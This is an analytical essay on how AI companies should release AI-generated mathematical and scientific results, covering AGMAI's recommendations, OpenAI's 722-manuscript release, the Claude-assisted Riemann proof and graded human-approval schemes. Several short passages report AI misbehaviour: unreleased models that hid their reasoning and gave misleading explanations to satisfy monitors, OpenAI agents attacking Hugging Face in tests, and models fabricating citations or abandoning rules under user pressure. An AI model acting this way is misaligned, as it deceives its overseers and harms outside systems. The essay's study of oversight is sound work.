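AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results responsibly, and received more than 600 replies. It says a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations, meaning more than supported any alternative, but not necessarily a majority. The respondents chose to take part, and the survey covered only one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. The group also worked fast, publishing its recommendations eight days after its public announcement, which Hairer (2026) dates to 21 September in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. The replies are good evidence that many mathematicians wanted rules, but weaker evidence that they agreed on these particular rules.

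The recommendations offer two routes. On the ordinary one, a responsible mathematician fully understands the paper, posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks about it. Some companies' results already appear in a similar way. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solve five open problems. Readers can ask these mathematicians about the work, though co-authorship doesn't prove that they understood every step.

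The second route is for results that nobody understands yet. AGMAI allows a company to publish these, and says it should publish significant ones as soon as possible, but gives the company duties that an author would normally have. Before release, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model write up each proof like a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terminology. AGMAI acknowledges that current models may not meet mathematicians' expectations, but says the company is still responsible for doing the best it can.

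The results should then go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of changes. For each result, the company should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. It should formalize proofs as far as possible, and state each paper's status clearly where formalization would cause too much delay. The recommendations also include a challenge file, which states the theorem separately so that software can test whether the Lean code proves it. A person still has to check that this file matches the theorem as written in English.

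When a company releases many results together, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. AGMAI also asks companies not to use mathematical results to market their models.

After release, the company should pay for people to work out what the results mean. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are. Existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the company or AGMAI, should decide who receives the money. Otherwise a company could fund workshops on the theorems that make it look best and leave the doubtful ones unexamined.

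The second route lets a company publish first and support understanding later, which is a large concession by people who value the authorship norm. AGMAI makes it reluctantly, since the same document asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

### The October release against the recommendations

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after AGMAI issued its recommendations, and said it had drawn on the recommendations. The table compares the release with the main duties of the second route. The verdicts are based on what the company had done or promised as of the first days after publication.

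| Recommendation | Verdict | What OpenAI did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release significant results promptly | Met | Announced more than 100 solved problems in September and published its results on 6 October | International Business Times |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Partly met | Included citations, but promised better ones in future releases | OpenAI |
| Write each proof up as a readable paper | Partly met | Published manuscripts, but promised better exposition in future releases | OpenAI |
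| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with recorded changes | Partly met | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations | OpenAI |
| Name the model | Not met | Called it only an internal frontier model | International Business Times |
| Publish the prompts | Not met | Did not release them | Engadget |
| Summarize the reasoning for each result | Partly met | Published summaries for 10 of 372 families | Free Press Journal |
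| Give time and cost for each result | Partly met | Gave an average, equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Engadget |
| Formalize where possible and state the status of the rest | Partly met | Published Lean proofs for many results and warned that others could have problems | Free Press Journal |
| Explain the choice of problems and report failures | Partly met | Reported about 4,000 problems posed | Free Press Journal |
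| Fund later understanding through independent institutions | Partly met | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs, without saying who would allocate the money | OpenAI |

"Partly met" covers very different amounts of work. The summaries cover ten families, less than 3% of the collection, while about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formalizations and is looking at community-hosted repositories, so some of these entries could improve.

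A week was too short to search the literature properly for 372 families of results. But lack of time doesn't explain why OpenAI did not meet at all the two recommendations that would have taken the least work, naming the model and publishing the prompts. By OpenAI's account, nearly every paper came from a single prompt, so there should have been few prompts to prepare. The company may have had commercial or security reasons for leaving out this information.

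Following a list of duties also doesn't make a result correct. Engadget described the breakthroughs as "confirmed by" the advisory group, AGMAI, but the group had not confirmed them. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, AGMAI stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, and called publication a first step towards human understanding. A company that consults outsiders on how to publish should say in the announcement whether those outsiders checked the mathematics.

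### Where the mathematicians disagree

Mathematicians published several statements on AI in 2026. They agree that understanding matters, but they don't agree on what a company should do with a correct proof that nobody understands.

The earliest, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), came out in June and sets the strictest standard for authors. A working group of 16 people wrote it over eight months after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration makes the human authors solely responsible for correctness and citations, and says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. Unlike AGMAI, it offers no separate route for a paper without an author who can take that responsibility.

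The declaration is less strict about what the author must explain. It suggests that professional organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments, which is less than an account of every step. It also has little power over companies. It notes that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions, and it asks collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else. A company that publishes on its own website without academic partners could ignore this request without putting any collaboration at risk. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), written by one of the declaration's 16 authors, reports more than 2,100 signatures within nine days and says that the work of getting people to respect the principles was only beginning.

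The Fields Medallists wrote their letter in about a week, shortly after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. They object that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. They also point out that AI-conceived ideas depend on willing mathematicians to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. More than 7,000 people had signed the letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts, but it contains no release rules, such as whom a company should appoint or how long it should wait. Martin Hairer, who signed it, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who did not, joined AGMAI, where they had to agree on details.

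The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a new organization, rejects the October release altogether. *The Association for Human Mathematics* (AHM, 2026) asks members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. AHM's statement of 7 October denies that the release advanced mathematics. AHM (2026) calls the publication of over 700 files a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If many specialists did so, AGMAI's second route would fail, because funding workshops is of little use if the right people won't attend. A company that relies on outsiders to understand its results later therefore needs their consent as well as money.

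The Harvard report takes nearly the opposite approach to AHM's. It recommends lasting partnerships with industry and supports repositories for AI-generated results. Much of the report is about how universities reward mathematicians. Universities have mostly hired and promoted them for proving theorems first, and the report recommends giving more credit for good exposition, including turning a verified machine proof into readable mathematics. AGMAI calls for companies to fund this work. The two proposals would work best together, because money alone may not persuade a young mathematician to spend a year explaining a machine's proof if hiring committees ignore the result.

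Some critics think mathematicians are defending habits that no longer serve them. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman argues that the declaration does more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values, and calls for new standards for judging machine-generated results. This criticism has some force against a rule that only a traditional author may publish, but less against a requirement that somebody understand the result. A reader who wants to use a theorem safely needs someone to question about it, whether or not that person wrote the paper.

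### 722 manuscripts at twenty hours each

The main practical objection is that people cannot keep up. If an expert needs 20 hours to review one manuscript, the 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. The 20-hour figure is an assumption, and it would be far too low for OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes report. At 100 hours each, the total would be about 40 years.

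A company could reduce the work by reviewing only one manuscript from each of the 372 families, which would take 7,440 hours, or about four years. It could also skip the main results with Lean proofs and review only the other 216 or so, which would take about two and a half years. But people who hold this position could not accept skipping those results, because a Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true without helping anyone understand it.

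A hundred specialists could split the eight years of work into less than four weeks of full-time work each. At an assumed $200 an hour, they would cost about $2.9 million, which a company that trains frontier models could afford. Finding the right hundred people is harder, because they have their own research and students, and some have pledged not to work for AI companies. Another release might also arrive before they finished. Ten releases of this size a year would occupy about 80 reviewers full time.

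One reply is that companies should publish fewer results. Five full-time specialists could review about 450 manuscripts a year at 20 hours per manuscript, and a company could start with the most important. This would preserve the norm, but the rest would stay unpublished while other people worked on the same problems. AGMAI's first principle, prompt release, is partly meant to prevent that. A company could avoid the backlog by giving its model fewer problems, and AHM would probably approve, since it complains that mathematicians never asked for this work. OpenAI has a reason to refuse, because it uses such problems to evaluate its models and would have to test them less or use problems whose answers are already known.

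The other reply is to accept AGMAI's second route, with its duties attached. This gets results to readers sooner, but it allows a company to publish a result before anyone understands it. And if the duties are voluntary, a company in a hurry will choose the second route for everything, because it can upload the files and promise workshops later instead of paying for expert time before it publishes.

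A company could remove most of this advantage by paying an independent institution before publishing each manuscript. Under the same assumptions, the payment would be $4,000, enough for 20 hours of expert time. Companies would then have a reason to leave out minor results, and readers would not have to rely on a promise. The payment would not guarantee that anyone took up the work, so each result would still need an accountable owner to answer questions and record corrections.

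The strict rule is easiest to justify for the few results that a company wants to advertise. A press release about a famous problem reaches millions of people who can't judge the proof, and it isn't much to ask that the company first find one or two experts who understand it. For the hundreds of lesser results, especially those with Lean proofs, the second route seems more useful than leaving them unpublished for years, if the company carries out the duties and labels the papers honestly.

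### What it means to understand an experiment

In mathematics, someone who fully understands a correct proof knows why the theorem is true. Experimental scientists often publish results without knowing why they occur. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't agree on how it works. A rule requiring an explanation of the mechanism would have kept this useful treatment out of the literature.

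A better standard for an experiment would require a person who can explain how the evidence supports the claim. That person should know why the team chose a particular control group, how the instruments were calibrated, which data the agent excluded, and what result would have counted against the hypothesis. At the robotic laboratory A-Lab, someone who understood how the robots identified compounds might have raised the critics' doubts before publication.

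Even someone who fully understands an experiment's design can't detect a contaminated sample or a mislabeled tube from the design alone. The owner of an experimental result therefore needs access to the raw data, the instrument logs and preferably the samples, and should have someone repeat a key measurement. If a robot ran the experiment overnight, the data and logs may be the only way to find out what happened.

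The Harvard report's division of roles suits this work well, since it comes from laboratory science. A chemist can answer for the synthesis and a statistician for the analysis, although neither could do the other's job. When an agent takes over one of these roles, the company should still name a person who answers for it. Otherwise the chemist and the statistician may each assume that the other has checked the agent's work.

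Much of AGMAI's second route would also apply to laboratory research, with some changes. Prompts and failed attempts are at least as important there as in mathematics, and money for understanding results later would go mainly towards repeating experiments.

Review capacity is a smaller problem for slow experiments. If a study of mice takes six months, 20 hours of expert review adds little to its cost or duration. The problem returns when agents run thousands of simulations or reanalyze public datasets, because they can produce papers almost as fast as proofs, and Lean can't check the papers.

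## The case for holding back results from unreleased models

When an unreleased model produces a proof, only the company can run that model again. Readers may therefore be unable to find out how the proof came about, even if the company names someone who understands it completely. Some critics think companies should hold such work back, though they disagree about which parts.

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, opens its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. It does not endorse the practice, and wrote its release rules only because companies do it anyway. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who wanted OpenAI to publish its failures, asks for less. In remarks to Scientific American quoted by Engadget, he objects to claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt. He wants people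 to treat these claims as unverified until they can run the model and replicate the results. The same reasoning applies to most other claims about how a model reached a theorem.

Neither demand requires a company to withhold a correct, finished proof until it releases the model. AGMAI wants significant results made public as soon as possible once they exist, so its request applies before a run starts. Sutherland's rule concerns what readers should believe after a result is published.

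### What outsiders can check without the model

A company that announces an AI result usually makes several claims at once: that a theorem is true, that one prompt was enough, perhaps what the run cost. Only some such claims depend on the model. For example, the claim that there was no contamination depends on whether the model's training data already contained the answer, or most of it.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it without the model? | What this means for approval |
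|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true (Lean proof available) | Yes, with the code and independent proof checkers, if a person also compares the formal statement with the English one | Approve without waiting for the model's release |
| The theorem is true (written proof only) | Yes, but an expert has to read it | Wait for a reader, or state that nobody has checked it |
| The AI system worked autonomously | No, they need complete logs and the model | Present it as the company's own account, and list every human intervention |
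| A single prompt was enough | No, they need the prompt, the model and several reruns | Publish the prompt and the number of runs, or drop the claim |
| The result cost a certain amount | No, they need the computing records | Call it an estimate, and say whether it includes failed runs |
| The model succeeds at a certain rate | No, they need the full list of problems and the model | Refuse any rate that comes without the full list |
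| The answer was not in the training data | No, they need the training data as well as the model | Claim only what a literature search can support |
| An experimental finding is real | Yes, with the data, the code and a repeated experiment | Wait for another team to repeat the key measurement, or label the finding preliminary |

Even releasing the model would not let outsiders check every claim about it, because they still couldn't see its training data. Claims about single prompts are also hard to check, because language models choose their words partly at random and an honestly reported result may not repeat. If a model solves a problem in one run out of ten, two failed reruns are weak evidence against the claim. Someone who reruns it ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success, and needs 22 runs to reach 90%.

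Reruns are more informative about success rates. OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model might solve those 372 every time and the others never, or it might have a 9% chance of solving each of the 4,000. Both would produce a release of about the same size. If outsiders reran 50 of the solved problems once each, they would see about 50 successes in the first case and four or five in the second. Every published theorem could be correct in either case, but only in the first would the model be a dependable tool for certain kinds of problem.

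Whether outsiders need access to a model to check a laboratory finding depends on what the model did. If it only suggested the experiment, another team can repeat the work without it. But if it counted the tumor cells in thousands of images, or decided which samples to discard, it was part of the measuring equipment, and outsiders can't examine the method without it. The company should then hold back the finding itself, and not just its claims about how it obtained the finding, until human scorers or a publicly available tool have obtained the same numbers from the raw data. A theorem doesn't raise this problem, because a proof checker gives the same result whichever model wrote the proof.

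### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, he was one of two staff mathematicians who examined the August theorem on the zeta function's zeros, so he already knew what the company's models could do in this area. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he posted a four-page note and a set of Lean files on his personal website, but no written proof. The note did not identify the version of Claude, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, citing Axios, reports that the model was unreleased.

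Alpöge published in his own name, and Anthropic declined to comment. But he had messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce the proof, and he wrote that "our leadership" shared his view of how to proceed. He also mentioned "a constraint to respect". The note appeared the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Anthropic's leaders seem to have had a say in the release of a result that did not carry the company's name. Publication controls should therefore cover whatever employees discover with internal models, as well as the company's own papers.

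Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, endorsed a statement certifying it. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the checkers examined whether the formal problem was the right one, the code compiled, the theorem matched the problem, and the proof was valid. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent programs on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the 17 million original lines could not interfere. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several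 programs also protects against bugs, because programmers who write the same checker in different languages are unlikely to make the same mistake.

The checkers also didn't have to trust a definition written for this proof, an advantage that few theorems offer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already given a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib.

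Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis, but his checks also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences.

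On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors. He is also writing an explanation of the mathematics with help from AI systems, but his 265-page draft still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

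None of these checks required access to the model, and they show almost nothing about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. In extracts from the note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits himself with steering the work towards a promising simple case and Claude with most of what followed. His account is the only evidence readers have for this division of labor. He warned in a footnote that his description of Claude's steps, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

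Alpöge misled people for three days by writing that a written version of the proof would exceed 250,000 pages, a figure that news outlets repeated. On 23 November he said that it had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had also let the code grow far longer than it needed to be. Not counting comments and blank lines, the compact version has less than half a percent as many lines. No Lean check could have exposed the joke, since padding doesn't make a proof invalid. Sutherland's rule works well here because under it readers could accept the theorem on 21 November and wait for evidence about everything else.

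### What waiting would cost

Holding back results until a model's release could have delayed the Riemann proof. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day of its large release, and ends just under six weeks later with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* gives the same duration. The OpenAI result concerned determinants connected with the work of Sergei Stepanov, whose 1969 proof of a simpler analogue was Alpöge's starting point. OpenAI's October model was still unreleased in late November, so a strict policy would have kept the result from Alpöge, though he might have found another route.

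The wait could also be permanent. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources described tests in which the models became difficult, or at times impossible, to control. Some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

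In replies to Axios, which IBTimes UK also reported, OpenAI said that its recently introduced safety rules could delay releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and raised the possibility of delaying or withholding models at its own expense. Neither company disputed the sources' descriptions in the replies the press reported. Axios did not name its sources, so readers can't judge how typical those descriptions are.

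If a model never becomes safe to release, a company that ties publication to release will never publish any of the correct theorems the model has produced. The loss could be much greater in medicine. Suppose two independent hospitals run trials that confirm an unreleased model's prediction that an existing drug treats a second disease. Delaying publication until the public could run the model would not benefit patients.

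The Axios report also strengthens Sutherland's position, because if models sometimes give misleading explanations, a published summary of a model's reasoning is weak evidence of how it found a proof. AGMAI asks companies to publish such summaries, and they can still help a mathematician follow the argument, but an approver shouldn't rely on one to establish that the model worked alone or had never seen the answer.

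### Giving outsiders partial access

Companies can let outsiders test some claims without releasing a model. In a supervised rerun, an outsider picks problems from the company's list and watches staff run the model on them. This suits the October release because 50 reruns, at about three hours each, would take about 150 hours, far less than the expert time needed to review 50 papers. Supervised reruns are not suitable for results like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which took some 880,000 agent-hours.

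To check its claims about the proofs, the company would have to use a copy of the model frozen before the results were published, and block its access to the published proofs. Otherwise the model could look up the answer. The problem grows over time because later models may train on the proofs. A company that deletes the old copy when it adopts a new model loses the best means of checking its claims.

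Temporary access would let reviewers choose their own problems, including ones they have solved but not published, as the organizers of the First Proof challenge did. That would measure the success rate better than any list the company supplies. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that one option under consideration is to offer advanced systems through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing their full capabilities. An interface that accepts only mathematical problems would reduce the danger of misuse, but the company would still be running the model, and researchers consider even internal use risky, according to the same report. Reviewers would also need contracts that let them report failures.

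Sharing stored prompts and outputs costs much less than having someone run the model. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt did this in a paper about a problem that, he says, GPT-5 solved without human help. He labeled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. This takes time, and a company with hundreds of papers might reasonably label sections instead of paragraphs.

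Transcripts can reveal help that a short announcement leaves out. Before Claude found the August zeta theorem, an initial run had failed, and Axios reports that employees then urged it to "believe in yourself". Such encouragement adds no mathematics, but readers need to know about the failed run to judge how often the model succeeds. A company could also leave failed runs out of the archive. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each log as soon as the run ends would make later tampering detectable, but it wouldn't show that the archive is complete.

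If a company committed to releasing the model by a set date, readers would know how long they had to take its word. For OpenAI's ten August results, the wait was only about five weeks. But a fixed date puts pressure on a company to release a model even if its own staff consider it unsafe. A better commitment would promise outsiders either the model or a supervised rerun by a set date. If the company missed the date, it would withdraw its claims about autonomy and success rates, but not the theorems.

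Outsiders can't run an unreleased model, but a company can sometimes reproduce the result with a public model before publication. If the public model finds a proof from the same prompt, outsiders can repeat that run. If it fails, that doesn't disprove the original claim, since the unreleased model may be better. The test is much weaker after publication, because a public model with web search can look up the proof.

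Prompts, logs and honest labels are enough for most theorems. But a company that wants to advertise its unreleased model's capabilities should arrange a supervised rerun first, because nobody else can check the claims behind the advertisement.

### Using only released models for research

A stricter proposal extends AGMAI's request to all of a company's internal research, so that staff would use only models that outsiders can also use. Other people could then test the model behind every result, and mathematicians outside the company would have the same tools as those inside.

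A serious concern is that publishing results from an unreleased model can be unfair to researchers who cannot use it. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent more than a decade on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he had shared the work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement but had not finished writing it up. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's unfinished draft, which is about 900 pages long, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Nobody has established that the draft is correct. A proof from a public model might also have come out before his, but Masullo could have used that model himself.

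There is also a safety argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so keeping a model from the public did not protect outsiders. If a company thinks a model is too dangerous for customers, it should have to explain why it can safely run thousands of copies for days on its own research.

The proposal would still be hard to carry out. Companies have to run unreleased models to learn what they can do and whether they are safe, and difficult mathematics is a useful test. AGMAI's narrower request allows this, since a company could use problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private. A ban on all internal research would go much further. Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, and a company that stopped using its best models for this work would fall behind any competitor that kept using them. It could avoid the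 ban by releasing each model sooner, which is the opposite of what the worried employees want.

Outsiders would struggle to enforce a rule that companies hold back results from unreleased models, because a finished proof doesn't show which model wrote it. A company could find a proof with an unreleased model, use a few well-chosen hints to get a public model to reproduce it, and publish only the public model's version.

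## The case for approval levels that rise with the stakes

Supporters of graded approval want the approval level to depend on how much harm a result could do. A company might let its staff publish a small lemma after a software check, but it would be reckless to release a drug finding the same way. Sending both to a committee would delay the lemma for no good reason, and a committee that had to read hundreds of lemmas would have little attention left for the drug finding.

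Companies already vary their checks informally. OpenAI had nine mathematicians examine its unit-distance disproof and five physicists examine its Yang–Mills proof, but it published about half of its October results without full verification. That looks sensible, since most of the October results were far less prominent. But when managers decide case by case, they can relax the checks whenever a competitor seems about to announce something similar. This is harder if the company has written down its approval levels before it has results to publish.

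### Where existing designs put human approval

Several designs published in 2026 specify where a person has to approve an AI system's research. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BLAZE with five checkpoints. At topic selection, a person judges whether the question is relevant, feasible and narrow enough. At idea formation, they consider novelty, evidence and the likely contribution. Before experiments begin, they review computing costs, sensitive data and other resources. The last two checkpoints, one for submission and one for ethics and authorship, come before anything leaves the project and cover the claims, evidence, reproducibility, presentation, attribution and responsible disclosure.

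BLAZE records who made each decision, when and why they made it, what it covers, and which version they approved. It also records a hash of the files, a digital fingerprint that lets an auditor confirm exactly what the person approved.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) divides the writing of a manuscript into eight approval gates, from scope to final release. Each gate has conditions that stop the work, such as a number that nobody can trace to data. AI reviewers may comment, but only the manuscript's owner can decide whether the science is valid, the methods are adequate, the evidence is sufficient and the paper is ready for release. The owner has to overrule an AI reviewer that approves an unsupported claim or misrepresents a source.

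*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a platform on which AI agents would need approval before starting research. An agent that spots a gap in the literature would send a proposal to the researcher responsible for the agent, who would have 48 hours by default to approve, revise or decline it. Institutions could change this limit to anywhere between 6 hours and 14 days. If the researcher did not answer, the platform would archive the proposal and the agent would not proceed. A human arbiter would decide separately whether to publish the paper, after AI reviewers had examined it. Silence should not count as approval at that stage either, because a paper shouldn't be released just because a manager overlooked an email.

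Jimenez and colleagues base approval on the kind of action. As a starting point, they suggest requiring a person's explicit, logged authorization for any physical experiment that an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention, and any release of an agent that can modify itself. They do not list publication, but some publications are irreversible too. A company can withdraw a false theorem with little lasting damage, but if it publishes a working method for breaking a cipher, attackers can still use the method after the paper is withdrawn.

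Most of these ideas are untested. Yao and colleagues report that BLAZE's approval points exist as records in their case studies. But those studies compared the files that four research systems left behind, with an AI model doing the scoring, and did not measure whether the approval points stopped any bad results. Dogah reports no empirical results, and Traxia's procedure for autonomous research exists only as a design. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to authorize an agent effectively in a working laboratory.

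Jha and colleagues tested Paper Pilot's rules on AI models rather than human approvers. They asked two models to write literature reviews with a citation for every subtopic, but included subtopics that none of the supplied papers covered. Without the rules, the models flagged none of the 90 gaps, and the stronger model fabricated about a quarter of its citations. With the rules, the models flagged 88 of the 90 gaps and fabricated no citations. This matters for approval because an owner can't make a decision about a gap that the agent has hidden.

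The rules were less reliable when a user put pressure on the models. In a preliminary test, the user replied with a demand for real citations and said the editor would not accept gaps. The weaker model gave in on 26 of 36 gaps, and the stronger one on 2 of 24. A company should therefore keep the permission to publish in a system that the agent doesn't control, since an impatient manager may be able to talk an agent out of approval rules that exist only as instructions.

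None of these designs has a full scale of approval levels. Paper Pilot uses the same eight gates and the same single approver for minor and major papers. BLAZE comes closer by requiring human approval for sensitive data, high-stakes interpretations and departures from the agreed protocol.

### The AI Scientist's workshop papers

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners arranged extra approvals for a submission because it would affect people outside the project. They wanted to know whether papers written entirely by their system, the AI Scientist, could pass peer review, so they chose three and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

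The team obtained consent from the workshop's organizers and the conference's leadership, and approval from a research ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Without telling anyone, it would have been experimenting on the reviewers without their knowledge. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. The team decided beforehand to withdraw any of its papers that the workshop accepted, because researchers had not yet agreed whether AI-generated papers belonged in the same venues as human work. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

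By most measures the stakes were low, since a false claim about neural networks in a workshop paper would hardly have hurt anyone. The team needed the extra approvals because the reviewers were giving their time to a test. A scale based only on the harm from a wrong result would have missed this, so outsiders' interests should be scored separately. Deciding on the withdrawal in advance also helped, because an acceptance is much harder to give up once it has become good publicity.

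### An illustrative scheme

One hypothetical, untested scheme has three approval levels and a security hold. Every result has an accountable owner, who can approve the release of routine results alone. At the next level, two specialists must agree, at least one of them from outside the project. One reads the whole argument, while the other concentrates on its weakest step and on whether the wording matches the evidence. At the highest level, approval comes from a release committee with at least one reviewer from outside the company. Under a security hold, nobody may publish or circulate the result until security specialists have decided how to handle it.

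The company scores each result on seven factors.

| Factor | 1: owner alone | 2: two specialists | 3: release committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | Software or a quick rerun can check the main claim | An expert needs days to check it | Checking takes months or a new experiment |
| Autonomy | People chose the main steps, or software has checked all of the agent's work | The agent chose the main steps, and software cannot check all of them | The agent ran physical experiments or acted on outside systems |
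| Harm if false | Readers lose some time | Others could waste large sums or abandon good work | Someone could be injured or get the wrong treatment |
| Harm if true | None that reviewers can foresee | Misuse would take years of further expert work | Misuse is realistic but would take further work |
| Prominence of the claim | A repository entry or preprint without an announcement | A company blog post or press release | A famous problem, a medical advance or an advertisement for a model |
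| Outsiders' interests | The work uses only published sources, and cites them | Others are working on the same question | The work uses other people's unpublished data, or experiments on people |
| Access to the model | Outsiders can run the model, or no claim depends on it | The company makes claims about the model that outsiders cannot check | The model made measurements that outsiders cannot reproduce |

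The score for "harm if true" can also be 4, which means readers could immediately use the result to do serious harm. A score of 4 triggers the security hold.

The most serious score sets the approval level. Yao and colleagues' BLAZE applies a similar rule when selecting hypotheses to test. It scores each one on six dimensions, including novelty and risk, and a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. For publication, this means that a proof's elegance can't compensate for its use of somebody else's unpublished data.

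A team that wants to publish has a reason to score its own work too low, so someone outside the project should also score each result independently. If the two scores differ, the company should use the higher one.

### Four results under the scheme

The table applies the scheme to four invented results.

| Factor | Formalized lemma | Unformalized proof of a famous conjecture | Enzyme finding | Weakness in a cipher |
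|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm if false | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm if true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Prominence of the claim | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Outsiders' interests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Access to the model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Level | Owner alone | Release committee | Release committee | Security hold |

An unreleased model proves a lemma, and the proof passes a Lean check. The company plans to add the proof to a repository without announcing it or explaining how the model found it. The owner can approve it after spending an hour or two comparing the formal statement with the English one, reading the list of axioms and searching for earlier proofs.

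The proof of the famous conjecture is 150 pages long, and no software has checked it. An announcement would attract attention around the world, however carefully the company worded it. The committee could ask for a formalization, give outside experts time to read the proof, or approve a release that clearly says nobody has verified the proof. If a Lean proof arrived, ease of checking would drop to 1, but the result would still go to the committee because the claim is so prominent. The committee's review would then be much shorter, and it would mostly need to make sure that the announcement didn't overstate the theorem.

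Release committees need options between approval and refusal. When BLAZE drafts a paper, it can accept, weaken, or reject a claim, or send it back for more evidence. A committee could likewise approve a proof but remove the claim that the model worked alone.

The enzyme finding starts from measurements that another laboratory has shared with the company but not published. An agent uses them to predict what the enzyme does, and the company's scientists confirm the prediction. Two biochemists could verify the experiment without asking where the measurements came from. Because of its score for outsiders' interests, the result goes to a committee that has to ask, which might prevent a dispute like the one over Anthropic's enzyme announcement in September 2026. The outside reviewer should come from neither laboratory.

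In the last case, an agent finds a way to recover secret keys from a cipher that banks use. A programmer can confirm the method within minutes by trying it on a test key, but an attacker could use it just as quickly. The result gets a low score on ease of checking, even though being easy to check makes it more dangerous.

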